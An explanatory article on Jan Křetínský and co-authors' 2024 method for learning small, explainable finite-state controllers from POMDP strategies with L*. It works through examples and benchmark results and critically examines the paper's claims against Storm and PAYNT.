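# Jan Křetínský on learning explainable and better-performing representations of POMDP strategies

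## Strategies with memory and why Křetínský wants them explained

Jan Křetínský is a computer scientist at Masaryk University in Brno. He works on verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as it should, and has long studied strategies, the rules that tell a machine which action to take next. Programs can compute good strategies, but the result is often a table with thousands of rows. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues presented a method for turning such a table into a small automaton in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024). They claim that the automaton is much smaller than the table and therefore easier to explain, and that it sometimes performs better than the original strategy. They also claim that the method can handle far larger problems than tools that search for an automaton directly.

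Křetínský wrote the paper with Alexander Bork of RWTH Aachen University, Debraj Chakraborty of Masaryk University, and Kush Grover and Stefanie Mohr of the Technical University of Munich. It appeared in 2024 at TACAS, a conference on tools for constructing and analysing systems. Křetínský's group in Brno, LiVe Lab, lists it on its project page *Explaining Controllers via Automata*.

### Acting without seeing the state

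The simplest model in this field is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent picks an action, moves to a random next state according to P, and sees which state it has reached. To maximize the probability of reaching some target, the agent needs no memory, because a rule based only on the current state can do as well as any other.

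In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only an observation, which several states may share. A hotel guest looking for her room during a power cut is in this position. Every door feels the same, so she cannot tell by touch whether to stop or walk on. If her room is the fifth, she can find it by counting the doors she passes.

A strategy for a POMDP is a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns an action, or a probability distribution over actions if the agent may randomise. It must return the same result for any two histories that look the same to the agent.

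One way to condense a history is a belief, a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes z′. For every state s′ that produces z′, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / P(b, a, z′),

where the sum runs over the states s the agent might have been in, and P(b, a, z′) is the overall probability of observing z′. States that do not produce z′ drop to zero. The belief keeps all that matters for the decision, so an agent that knows its belief can forget the history behind it.

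A finite-state controller condenses the history differently. It is a Mealy machine, an automaton with a finite set of nodes, including a starting node, and two functions. When the agent is in node n and observes z, γ(n, z) gives the action and δ(n, z) gives the next node. The current node is the agent's entire memory. The hotel guest needs five nodes, one for each number of doors passed from zero to four. In the first four, a guest who touches a door walks on and moves to the next node, and in the fifth, the guest opens the door.

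### Why the best strategy can be out of reach

Five nodes are enough in the hotel because the guest knows when to stop. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives a three-state example in which no number of nodes is enough. The agent starts in state s0 and earns a reward of 1 only if it takes action β in state s1. Action α moves it from s0 to s1 with probability 1/2. The two states look identical, so the agent never learns whether it has arrived. After one α it believes it is in s1 with probability 1/2, and after two with probability 3/4. If it takes α for n steps and then β, its expected reward is 1 − (1/2)^n.

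Waiting one more step always raises that number. A deterministic controller needs n + 1 nodes to wait n steps, so for every such controller there is a larger one that does better. Strategies can approach the value 1, but none reaches it.

Anyone can work out this ceiling by hand, but no general procedure exists. The objectives here are the probability of eventually reaching a goal and the expected total cost or reward on the way there, with no limit on the number of steps and no discount on later rewards. For these objectives, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether the best achievable value exceeds a given threshold, or whether a given strategy is optimal. Bork and colleagues cite a 2003 article by Madani, Hanks and Condon for the undecidability of both problems. Roughly, they are undecidable because the right decision may depend on the whole history, which can grow without limit.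 Tools for POMDPs therefore have to settle for good strategies with a proven minimum level of performance.

### Two routes to a good strategy

Storm is a model checker, a program that computes whether a probabilistic model meets a requirement. It treats every belief as a state of a new MDP in which nothing is hidden, then solves that MDP by standard methods. The new MDP usually has infinitely many states, so Storm explores some of the beliefs and stops at the rest, which are called cut-offs. It assigns each cut-off the value that a simple, precomputed strategy would achieve from there. The agent could follow that strategy, so when the value is a reward, it is never higher than the best the agent could achieve. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann ran this on models with tens of thousands of states and found that the lower bounds were mostly less than 10% off.

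Cut-offs can still make a strategy slightly worse and much harder to understand. In *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) describe a tiny POMDP with infinitely many reachable beliefs. The agent does best by taking the same action every time, which gets it to its target in 4 steps on average. Storm unfolded 1,000 beliefs, chose actions at random at the cut-off, and produced a strategy that averages about 4.1 steps, whereas a controller with a single node would have been optimal.

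PAYNT, the second tool, searches for that controller directly. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes its search, which starts with one-node controllers and adds memory where it seems to help. The paper's example is a maze with two cells that look alike, where the best move is to go right in one and left in the other. A deterministic controller with one node has to make the same move in both. A second node lets the agent tell the cells apart by how it got there.

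The problem is that the number of candidate controllers grows quickly with the number of nodes. A controller needs an action and a next node for each pair of node and observation. The maze has four actions and six observations, so there are up to 4^6 = 4,096 controllers with one node, 8^12 (about 69 billion) with two, and 12^18 (roughly 27 billion billion) with three.

PAYNT evaluates whole families of controllers instead of trying them one at a time. For each family, it computes how well an agent could do if it were free to act differently in states that look the same. If even this agent falls short of the best value found so far, PAYNT discards the family. If the agent doesn't use this freedom, its strategy is a genuine controller and PAYNT keeps it. Otherwise PAYNT splits the family and repeats the test on the parts. In a second small POMDP from *Search and Explore*, the best strategy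 needs three nodes. PAYNT covered about 20 billion candidates in 545 model-checking runs. It found the best controller after 105 runs and used the rest to prove that no three-node controller was better. The same problem is trivial for Storm because the POMDP has only nine beliefs.

Bork and colleagues judge such tools by the quality of the strategy, the size and explainability of its representation, and how well the computation scales. They report that Storm scales reasonably well, but its table is even larger than the POMDP's state space, and the cut-offs lower the strategy's quality. PAYNT typically finds better strategies and represents them compactly, but it "does not scale at all" once a strategy requires a larger automaton.

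Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the two tools in a loop, in which PAYNT's controllers replace Storm's crude fallback at the cut-offs and Storm's strategies guide PAYNT's search. They tested it on a synthetic problem designed to be hard for both tools, where the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Storm's strategy took 18,870 steps on average and PAYNT's took 8,223, while the loop found the optimum of 4,805. Bork co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one, but the 2024 experiments compared against PAYNT alone and not the loop, so a win over PAYNT does not necessarily mean a win over the best available method.

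### Decision trees for strategies without memory

Křetínský was trying to make strategies readable long before he worked on POMDPs. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015), which he co-wrote, addresses a debugging problem. When a model checker finds that a protocol can fail too often, the counterexample is a strategy that steers the protocol into failure. A programmer has to understand that strategy to repair the protocol. The paper argues that a simple strategy that reaches the error slightly less often is more useful to her than a huge description of the optimal one.

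They represented strategies as decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions about the state and the action. To decide which choices the tree should include, they defined the importance of a state as the probability that a run passes through it, given that the run ends in failure. They estimated this from 10,000 simulated runs and gave the learning algorithm each state as many times as it had appeared in those runs. Then they pruned the tree as far as they could while keeping the error in the strategy's value to about 1%.

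For a mutual exclusion protocol with some 10^13 states, they got a tree with 19 nodes. The tree pointed to one command as a possible cause of the bug, and in that command's source code they found the fault, a scheduler that sometimes grants access when it should not. For zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses, they reduced a list of 60,463 states to a tree with 7 nodes. This tree showed the problem more directly, which is that an address conflict may stay unresolved if a device detects it too late.

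A 1% error does little harm in debugging, but it could invalidate the proof that a controller is safe. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) therefore built *dtControl*, a tool whose trees reproduce the original decisions exactly or, where the original permits several actions in a state, keep one of them. Their main example is a heating system for ten rooms, two of which have heaters. The original controller was a table of 52,488 state-action pairs. Standard tree learning reduced this to 8,648 decision nodes, which is still unreadable. When the algorithm could choose among the permitted actions as it built the tree, always preferring the one shared by the largest number of states, the tree had only 3 decision nodes. It shows that the building needs temperature sensors in only two rooms.

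Such a reduction can go too far. *dtControl 2.0*, the follow-up by Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), considers a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should, as a secondary aim, stay close to it. Stored as a table, the controller filled 418 MB. A tree with 3 nodes kept the car safe but was of no practical use, because the car braked to minimum speed and did not keep up. When the team supplied questions derived from the equations of motion, they got a tree with 11 nodes that kept every permitted action and was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model.

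All of these trees take the current state as input, so they suit strategies that need no memory. Ashok and colleagues note that if a strategy has finite memory, one can treat each pair of state and memory node as a single larger state and learn a tree over those. But the tree is readable only if the memory means something to the reader. Storm's strategies for POMDPs have one memory node per explored belief, and this large memory is what needs explaining. The 2024 paper addresses this with an algorithm that queries the strategy for its actions after various sequences of observations and uses the answers to work out how few nodes are enough.

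### What the explanations are for

Křetínský's reasons for wanting strategies explained have broadened along with his work. In 2015 he was writing mostly for a programmer looking for a bug. By 2021 he and his co-authors were writing that a controller must be explainable for engineers to trust and implement it and for authorities to certify it. He has since won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council for his project InOVation&CS. According to the official project description on CORDIS, *Trustworthy smart systems*, systems built from data rather than design are even harder to verify than traditional ones and "not explainable enough to be responsibly deployed".

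Part of Křetínský's ERC project is to document how automatically built controllers reach their decisions. In Masaryk University's announcement of the grant, *MU will host its 15th ERC grant*, he gave the example of a car accident. Such documentation, he said, lets people say why the car acted as it did and that the decision was right. According to the announcement, European legislation requires this kind of documentation for systems that use AI.

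The 2024 paper bears on that aim only indirectly, because its experiments use only strategies from Storm, which computes them from an explicit model rather than from data. The method should also work with strategies from other sources, because it needs only the action that follows a given sequence of observations, which a neural network can also supply. Bork and colleagues mention neural networks, along with tables, as representations that even a domain expert can hardly hope to understand.

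While he was still in Munich, where his group tested explainable controllers on a warehouse robot arm, Křetínský told Petrovičová in *MU's multi-graduate directs research in the field of verification* that explainable AI is "extremely vague at the conceptual level" and that even the leading companies were struggling to define it. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors use the number of nodes as a proxy for explainability and add that an automaton is easier to explain when its structure is deterministic.

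## Learning the automaton, worked through on a four-cell robot

Bork and colleagues build on L*, an algorithm that Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. L* reconstructs a hidden automaton, which in the original version reads a word letter by letter and then accepts or rejects it. One program, the learner, sends two kinds of query to another, the teacher. A membership query checks whether the hidden automaton accepts a given word. An equivalence query checks whether an automaton proposed by the learner is correct. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a word that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

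The learner records the answers in a table. *DFA learning*, a set of notes from the University of Oxford, calls the row labels access words and the column labels test words. Each access word leads to some state of the automaton. The entry for access word u and test word v shows whether the automaton accepts u followed by v. If two access words have identical rows, the learner assumes for now that they lead to the same state. The table is closed if adding a letter to an access word always gives a row that some access word already has. Each letter then leads from each state to a known state, so the learner can read an automaton off the table. A counterexample supplies a new test word that separates two words the learner had assumed lead to the same state. This can happen only finitely often because the hidden automaton has finitely many states.

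A controller has to output actions, so Bork and colleagues use a later version of L* for Mealy machines. Their teacher works from a strategy table, which pairs observation sequences with the action the original strategy takes after each. The membership query becomes an output query, in which the learner submits a sequence of observations and gets back an action. In the equivalence query, the teacher compares a proposed controller with every row of the table. It either confirms the match or returns a sequence for which the controller's action differs from the one in the table.

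Sometimes the teacher has no action to return. If a sequence is missing from the strategy table, the teacher answers "don't care", written †, and the controller may do anything there. If the sequence can occur but the original strategy has no properly computed action for it, perhaps because the solver stopped exploring there, the teacher answers "don't know", written χ. A don't-know entry needs a real action before an agent can use the controller.

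### The robot

The paper's running example is a robot on a two-by-two grid. Cells 0 and 1 form the top row, cells 2 and 3 the bottom row, and the robot has to reach cell 3. It begins in a separate start state with its own observation, i, where the only action, s, places it in one of the four cells at random. It can then try to move up, down, left or right, but each attempt fails with probability 1/2 and leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows b in cells 0 and 2, y in cell 1 and g in cell 3.

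The strategy table has three rows. After i, the robot takes action s. After i b, it goes right, and after i y, it goes down. The table has no row for i g because a robot that sees g has arrived.

The learner now sets up its own table. The columns are the observations, again without g, and the rows are the empty sequence and the three sequences of length one. Each entry is the teacher's answer for the sequence formed by appending the column's observation to the row's sequence.

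| | i | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | s | † | † |
| i | † | right | down |
| b | † | † | † |
| y | † | † | † |

Most entries are don't-cares because every sequence in the strategy table begins with i. Only the first row is an upper row so far. Upper rows become the nodes of the controller, and lower rows determine where each transition goes. The table is not closed, since neither row i nor row b matches the upper row. While it is learning, the algorithm treats † as a symbol like any other, so † and s count as different. Rows i and b therefore both move up. Row y is identical to row b, so it can stay a lower row.

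Each new upper row needs its own extensions, so the learner adds the lower rows i i, i b, i y, b i, b b and b y. Their entries are for sequences of three observations, which the strategy table doesn't contain, so they are all don't-cares and the new rows match row b. The table is now closed and gives a controller with three nodes. In the starting node, the robot plays s on i and the controller moves to the second node. There the robot goes right on b or down on y, and the controller moves to the third node, where every entry is a don't-care. The controller agrees with all three rows of the strategy table, so the teacher returns no counterexample.

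The last step is minimisation. Two nodes can merge if they never prescribe different actions for the same observation and the nodes that follow them can also merge. Here the starting node has an action only for i, the second has actions only for b and y, and the third has none, so all three merge into a single node with the rule "s on i, right on b, down on y".

A move that works half the time takes two attempts on average. From cell 1 or cell 2 the robot needs one successful move, so two attempts. From cell 0 it needs two successful moves, so four attempts, and from cell 3 it needs none. The average after landing is (4 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2 attempts. Under this rule the robot always takes a shortest route, so a robot that could tell all four cells apart would need just as many attempts on average.

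The strategy table doesn't contain this rule, however, because it only covers sequences of at most two observations. With probability 1/4, the robot lands on b, fails to move and sees b again, which gives the sequence i b b. In the three-node controller, the action after this sequence was still a don't-care, and only the merge turned it into "right". Bork and colleagues introduce don't-cares as marks for sequences that can never occur, but their formal definition assigns one to every sequence missing from the table, including i b b.

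The merge happens to give the robot the best possible behaviour, but merging can also go wrong. Suppose the strategy table for the hotel guest, who has to open the fifth door, stopped after two doors. It would contain only the action "walk on", so the learner would produce one node and the guest would walk past her room. The equivalence query would not detect this error, because it compares the controller only with rows in the table.

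### When the first guess is wrong

The robot example needs no counterexample, but the hotel guest example does if the guest's table covers all five doors. The learner first sees that she walks on after one door and after two, so it proposes a single node where she always walks on. The teacher returns the sequence of five doors as a counterexample, because she should open after it. With tests of one to five doors as columns, the rows for zero to four doors passed all differ because each has a different number of doors left. The learner ends up with these five rows and a sixth containing only don't-cares. Minimisation merges the sixth into another row, leaving the expected five nodes.

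Bork and colleagues define the set of columns as suffix-closed, meaning that if a sequence is a column, so is every ending (suffix) of it. But in both the conference paper and the extended version, their algorithm adds the counterexample's beginnings (prefixes) as columns. This makes no difference in the hotel, because all doors feel the same and so every prefix is also a suffix.

In other cases the algorithm as printed can get stuck. One example is a strategy with two observations, x and y, that is defined for sequences of any length and always plays action a, except that it plays c on the second y in a row after an x. The learner begins with one node that always plays a, and the teacher can return x y y as a counterexample. The learner then adds the columns x y and x y y from its prefixes. The strategy ends x y y with c and x y with a, no matter what came before, so the rows remain identical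 and the learner proposes the same controller again. The teacher can then return the same counterexample forever. Adding the suffix y y as a column would make the rows differ, because the strategy ends y y with c directly after an x and with a at the start.

Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, credit Rivest and Schapire with showing that a single suffix of the counterexample is enough for L* to make progress. They add that the procedure for finding it is tricky to implement correctly. "Prefixes" may therefore just be a slip in the write-up. The code would show whether it is, and *Artifact for Paper* (2023), the software package released with the experiments, includes Storm's modified source files.

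### Is the result the smallest possible?

According to Bork and colleagues, the method produces "the smallest possible FSC [finite-state controller] for the represented strategy". This is true if the strategy has an action for every sequence, because L* never creates two nodes that behave identically. Don't-cares make the smallest size much harder to guarantee.

The order of merging can affect how many nodes remain. Imagine four nodes in a row, each of which conflicts only with its immediate neighbours. If a program merges the first with the third and the second with the fourth, two nodes remain. If it starts by merging the first with the fourth, three remain, because the second and third conflict with each other and each also conflicts with a member of the merged pair. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a finite list of examples is NP-complete, a result due to Gold and to Angluin,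 and no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

The paper does not describe how its method picks the nodes to merge or prove that the result is minimal. A program could try every combination for a handful of nodes, so the claim that the result is the "smallest possible" may well hold for many of the controllers in the experiments. For larger ones, it is safer to assume only that the result is small.

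### Storm as the teacher

A program can answer the two queries from Storm's output, so nobody has to write out the full strategy table. Storm assigns an action to each belief it has explored. For an output query, the program follows the observation sequence from the initial belief and returns Storm's action for the belief it reaches. The sequence contains no actions, but the program can fill them in along the way because Storm's strategy is deterministic. If the sequence leads to no explored belief, the answer is a don't-care.

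With this teacher, the strategy itself prescribes what the robot does on longer sequences, so its behaviour there no longer depends on merging. After i b, the robot is equally likely to be in cell 0 or cell 2. If it tries to go right and sees b again, the move has failed. Failure is equally likely in both cells, so the belief has not changed. The teacher works from beliefs, so it also answers "right" for i b b and for any number of further b's. The learner now finds four distinct rows instead of three. The extra row belongs to i y, after which the robot can see y again but never b. The four rows merge into the same single node as before.

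For the equivalence query, the program picks one observation sequence for each belief and checks whether the controller gives Storm's action after that sequence. This test is weaker than the definition requires, because two sequences can lead to the same belief but to different nodes of the controller. If the program tests only one of them, it can miss a wrong action after the other.

The don't-know entries come from cut-offs, where Storm stops exploring. At a cut-off, Storm has no action of its own, only the number of one of its simple fallback strategies. The teacher returns this number as a mark, such as χ₀ or χ₁. In what Bork and colleagues call the "base" version, the marks stay in the finished controller. When the controller first outputs χ₁, the agent switches to fallback strategy 1 and stays with it. A full explanation of the agent's behaviour would therefore have to cover the fallback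 strategies as well as the nodes.

The base version is meant to copy Storm's strategy exactly, so it should have the same value. The published values match, to the number of digits given, on every benchmark where learning finished except *stand-tiger-95*. The aim there is to maximise a reward, and the results are 50.38 for Storm and 20.41 for the base version. The paper does not discuss the difference, which could be due to a misprint, a fault in the learned controller or something else.

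Any intended change to the strategy comes afterwards, when Bork and colleagues can use one of two rules to replace the don't-know marks with ordinary actions. The resulting strategy differs from Storm's and may be better or worse.

### Checking safety instead of the table

Learning from Storm requires Storm to compute a whole strategy in advance, and the equivalence query tests only whether the controller agrees with that strategy, which may be poor. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a method called CPLUS. Chakraborty is the only author it shares with the 2024 paper, and part of his funding came from Křetínský's ERC grant.

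CPLUS looks for a controller that avoids all bad states forever with a probability above some threshold α. It sends the output queries to DESPOT, a planner that simulates possible futures after a given history and recommends an action. DESPOT only has to plan for the histories that come up during learning. Storm replaces the equivalence query by calculating how safe the proposed controller is. A fixed controller leaves no choices in the POMDP, so the result is a finite Markov chain, which Storm can check in polynomial time, even though finding a safe enough strategy is undecidable.

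If the controller is not safe enough, Storm returns a finite set of runs that end in a bad state and whose combined probability is high enough to break the requirement. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where the planner would have acted differently and adds one suffix as a new column, following Rivest and Schapire. If it finds no such point, it reports failure.

In the paper's example, a robot on a grid of four columns and three rows sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot must stay safe with probability at least α = 0.7. The first controller has one node and always goes right. Four successful moves in a row take the robot off the grid, and Storm computes the probability of this as 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The controller fails because at most 0.3 is acceptable. With one more column in the observation table, CPLUS learns a controller with four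 nodes that goes right three times and then moves up and down between safe cells. If the first three moves all succeed, the robot stays safe forever. This has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the controller passes.

Any controller CPLUS returns is thus guaranteed to meet the safety threshold in the model, however bad the planner's advice was. The controller doesn't have to match the planner's strategy, because the search ends as soon as a controller is safe enough. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any strategy exceeds the threshold, some finite-state controller does too, so considering only finite-state controllers does not rule out a solution.

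CPLUS is certain to finish with a controller if the planner's strategy can be written as a finite-state controller and exceeds the threshold by some margin. The margin is necessary because DESPOT maximises safety only indirectly, by minimising a penalty for reaching a bad state, and it discounts that penalty more the further ahead it lies. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, reaching a bad state in 50 steps counts about 8% as much as reaching one immediately. If either condition fails, CPLUS may still find a safe controller, but it may also report failure or never stop.

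The experiments included five random 20-by-20 grids with holes, where the robot had to stay safe with probability above 0.5. CPLUS found no controller for any of them, while PAYNT found one-node controllers for four of the five in about a hundredth of a second. In a corridor where the robot must go right 50 times and then down, PAYNT found nothing within its 600-second limit. CPLUS took 139 seconds to find a 53-node controller that reaches the target with probability above 0.99.

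## Benchmarks where the learned automaton does better or worse

A controller that copied Storm's strategy would have the same value as the original, so any improvement must come from the don't-know entries at the cut-offs. Bork and colleagues replace these entries and keep every action that Storm computed properly.

For example, in the tiny POMDP where Storm's random fallback wastes steps, a controller can avoid this by repeating its earlier action at the cut-off. The benchmark *problem-storm* appears to be this POMDP. Both of the paper's replacement rules reduce the expected cost on that benchmark from 4.75 to 4, the optimum.

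### Three versions of each controller

The base version leaves the don't-know marks and Storm's fallbacks in place.

Heuristic 1 replaces a mark with a random choice among the actions that the controller already takes after the same observation. Let #(o) be the number of transitions under observation o that have a proper action, and #(o, a) the number of those that have action a. The agent then takes a with probability

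#(o, a) / #(o).

Suppose a controller has five nodes. On observation b, it goes right in three of them and down in one, and the fifth has a don't-know mark. In the fifth node, the agent will now go right with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4. If a controller has no proper action for b in any node, it keeps Storm's fallback. The formula counts transitions and ignores how often the agent uses them, so a node the agent almost never reaches counts as much as one it visits on every run. Křetínský's 2015 work on decision trees instead weighted states by how often they appeared in simulated failures.

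Heuristic 2 turns every don't-know into a don't-care and minimises the controller again. The merging then determines what the agent does at the former cut-offs. The new controller is still deterministic and usually smaller.

Both heuristics assume that actions from before the cut-off will also work after it. This assumption would be wrong for the hotel guest, who has to do something at the fifth door that she never did at the first four.

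### The overall count

Bork and colleagues tested the method on 34 models from the benchmark collection of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Those models were chosen to show the strengths and weaknesses of Storm and PAYNT, so the counts below are a poor guide to how often learning would help in practice. Each run had two processor cores, 64 GB of memory and one hour. Storm ran with its default settings, and the learning times include Storm's running time.

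Learning finished on 28 of the 34 models. In the full result tables, the best of the three versions beats Storm's strategy on 11 of these, matches it on 16 and does worse on one. Four of the 11 gains are on models with names like *problem-storm*, which seem to have been built to be difficult for one of the tools.

Neither heuristic is reliable by itself. Heuristic 1 does better than the base version on 8 models, worse on 8 and the same on 12. Heuristic 2 does better on 8, worse on 11 and the same on 6, and its evaluation ended in an error on the other 3. Of the 11 models that improved with at least one heuristic, three improved only with Heuristic 1 and three only with Heuristic 2. Bork and colleagues therefore recommend a portfolio, in which the user computes all three versions and keeps the best. This adds little time, since learning takes well under a second on most benchmarks.

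PAYNT and the learner both finished on 21 models. PAYNT's controller has the better value on 9, the learned one on 5, and they tie on 7. The learner took less than a second on each of the 21, whereas PAYNT took up to 47 minutes. Only the learner finished on 7 other models, only PAYNT finished on 2, and neither finished on 4.

The table lists the value for a selection of models, with the number of nodes in brackets. For Storm, the bracketed number is the size of the Markov chain the learner starts from.

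| Model and aim | Storm | Base | Heuristic 1 | Heuristic 2 | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *problem-storm-extended*, low cost | 3009 (64) | 3009 (61) | 98 (62) | 98 (1) | 98 (1) |
| *refuel-20*, high probability | 0.14 (46) | 0.14 (4) | 0.23 (4) | 0.23 (3) | time-out |
| *hallway2*, high reward | 0.05 (4,517) | 0.05 (16) | 0.16 (17) | 0.06 (12) | time-out |
| *grid-avoid-4-0*, high probability | 0.80 (10) | 0.80 (5) | 0.93 (6) | 0.71 (3) | 0.93 (3) |
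| *query-s3*, high reward | 415.66 (124) | 415.66 (16) | 412.67 (16) | 345.91 (8) | 486.78 (2) |
| *rocks-12*, low cost | 38 (9) | 38 (2) | 38 (2) | infinite (1) | time-out |
| *problem-storm-paynt-combined*, low cost | 8.98 (12) | 8.98 (7) | infinite (7) | 7.67 (3) | 7.67 (3) |
| *stand-tiger-95*, high reward | 50.38 (15) | 20.41 (4) | 20.41 (4) | 20.41 (4) | 2.99 (2) |
| *drone-4-1*, high probability | 0.75 (3,217) | time-out | time-out | time-out | 0.87 (1) |

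### Where learning helped

The largest gain is on *problem-storm-extended*, a version of *problem-storm* with about 100 states. Both heuristics reduce the cost from 3009 to 98, and Heuristic 2 does so with a single node. But PAYNT also finds a one-node controller with cost 98 in less than a second, so learning improves on Storm here but not on PAYNT.

The result on *refuel-20*, a model with 6,834 states, is more useful. Storm took 73 seconds to compute a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 0.14. About a second later, Heuristic 2 produced a three-node controller that reaches it with probability 0.23. PAYNT timed out. In the 2023 experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which had a 15-minute limit and ran on a different computer, PAYNT alone reached 0.02, and the loop that combines it with Storm reached 0.24 after 386 seconds. The learner came close to the loop's probability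 in about a fifth of the time. It is unknown how close either result is to the optimum, because the best proven upper bound is 0.99.

PAYNT's 0.02 also shows that a time-out in the 2024 tables doesn't mean PAYNT can't find any controller. In 2023 it found one for *rocks-12*, with a cost of 42, and one for *drone-4-2*, with a probability of 0.95, but the 2024 paper lists a time-out for both.

On *hallway2*, Bork and colleagues highlight the paper's largest reduction, from 4,517 states to 12 nodes. The 12-node controller earns a reward of 0.06, barely more than Storm's 0.05. A 17-node controller from Heuristic 1 triples Storm's reward to 0.16. For either controller, the whole computation took at most 15 seconds, including 9 for Storm.

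Small size can also be misleading. Bork and colleagues write that on six of the seven models where only the learner finished, the learned controllers are the smallest in the literature. But on three of the seven, *grid-large-20-5*, *grid-large-30-5* and *network-prio-2-8-20*, Storm's Markov chain had only two states. The learned controller has one node and probably does little more than switch to Storm's fallback. There would then be no proper actions to generalise from, which would explain why Heuristic 1 changes nothing on these three models and why the evaluation of Heuristic 2 failed on them.

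### One grid, two outcomes

In *grid-avoid-4-0*, a robot that cannot observe its position starts at a random place on a four-by-four grid and has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Heuristic 1 raises the robot's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.93, while Heuristic 2 lowers it to 0.71, although both replace the same don't-know entries.

PAYNT's controller, which also reaches 0.93, goes right once and then alternates between right and down. A random mix of right and down comes closer to this pattern than repeating either action, which may be why Heuristic 1 does well. Heuristic 2 must choose a single action for each node and observation. The same happens on the related model *grid-avoid-4-01*, where Heuristic 1 raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.90 and Heuristic 2 lowers it to 0.67. PAYNT does slightly better there, with 0.93, but it took 726 seconds, while the learner took less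 than one.

### Where learning fell short

On *query-s3*, PAYNT took 171 seconds to find a controller with two nodes and a reward of 486.78. The base version of the learned automaton has 16 nodes and a reward of 415.66, and both heuristics make it worse. The learner reproduced a strategy that was more complicated than necessary and not very good, and it cannot detect this because it never searches for a better one. On the smaller *query-s2*, PAYNT took 5 seconds, and its controller was again smaller and had a higher reward, with two nodes and 486.69 against nine nodes and 395.66.

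The quality of the result depends heavily on how Storm is set up. On *4x3-95*, Heuristic 1 raises the reward from 0.56 to 0.76, one of the 11 gains, but Andriushchenko and colleagues got 1.62 by running Storm for about one second. On *rocks-12*, every version of the learned controller has a cost of at least 38. Storm alone reached the optimal cost of 20 in 15 seconds when Andriushchenko and colleagues switched on clipping, an option that links an unexplored belief to a similar one. Bork and colleagues point out that their method would benefit from better input, but they tested it only with the default settings.

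Sometimes a heuristic makes the expected cost infinite. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann define the total cost of a run as the sum of all costs until the agent reaches the goal, so the total grows forever if the agent never gets there. Suppose a strategy reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.99 and otherwise walks in circles. Its expected number of steps is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × ∞, which is infinite. PRISM, another model checker, returns infinity whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1.

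An infinite cost therefore means only that the agent might never arrive. A strategy that fails once in a hundred runs gets the same score as one that always fails. Heuristic 2 gives an infinite cost on *rocks-12*, *rocks-16* and *grid-large-10-5*, and Heuristic 1 does so on *grid-large-10-5* and *problem-storm-paynt-combined*. This can happen with Heuristic 1 if the agent needs an action at the cut-off that the controller never takes after that observation, because the formula then gives the action probability zero. It can happen with Heuristic 2 if the heuristic merges nodes whose actions together lead the agent in a circle.

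The six time-outs occurred on three drone models, two network models and *lanes-100-combined-new*. On *drone-4-1*, PAYNT found a one-node controller with a probability of 0.87 after 2,250 seconds. On the lanes model, it took 3 seconds to find a one-node controller with about half the cost of Storm's strategy.

These failures probably depend more on the number of observations than on the size of Storm's strategy. Learning succeeded on *hallway2*, where Storm's strategy has 4,517 states, but failed on *network-2-8-20*, where it has 871. The learner's table needs a lower row for every pair of node and observation, and each row has at least one column per observation. That makes at least 400 entries per node for *hallway2*, which has 20 observations, and about 1.4 million for *network-2-8-20*, which has 1,173. Learning can still succeed with even more observations if one or two nodes are enough,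 as on *rocks-16*. The lanes model has only 11 observations, so its difficulty must have another cause, perhaps the number of nodes needed to copy Storm's strategy.

Bork and colleagues call their approach "incomparably more scalable" than direct search. The running times support this for most benchmarks, but not for the drone and lanes models.

### Is the result provably at least as good?

Bork and colleagues also write that their heuristics "provably perform equal or better than the baseline". This can't be true of either heuristic alone, since both often lower the value, so it must refer to the portfolio, which takes the best of the three versions. If the base version has the same value as Storm's strategy, the portfolio can't be worse than Storm.

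The argument is sound, but *stand-tiger-95* doesn't fit it. Storm's value there is 50.38, and all three learned versions have 20.41. Andriushchenko and colleagues also list 50.38 as the value of the controller they extracted from Storm, so that number is less likely to be a misprint or an estimate that no actual controller achieves. The error is more likely to be in the 20.41. Either someone recorded it wrongly or the learned controller is not a correct copy, which is possible because the equivalence query tests only one observation sequence per belief.

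Bork and colleagues count this model as a success because PAYNT's value is even lower, at 2.99. A user who wants the guarantee to hold in practice can add Storm's original strategy to the portfolio as a fourth candidate. The result is then never worse than Storm's, but on a model like this one the user would get the large strategy instead of the small automaton.

### Learning from a neural network instead

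*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also turns an existing strategy into a small controller, but the strategy is a neural network. The method, Lexpop, trains the network by trial and error in a simulation of the POMDP, records over a million steps of the network's behaviour, and extracts a controller from them. Storm then computes the controller's exact value, which would be intractable for the network itself.

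They tested two ways of extracting the controller. Alergia, an older algorithm for learning automata, merges histories after which the network's behavior is statistically similar. The other method trains a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values, each of which becomes a node. The team set the maximum to three in these experiments, which is why this method produced three-node controllers. With either method, both the action and the next node can be random, whereas in the 2024 paper only the action can be.

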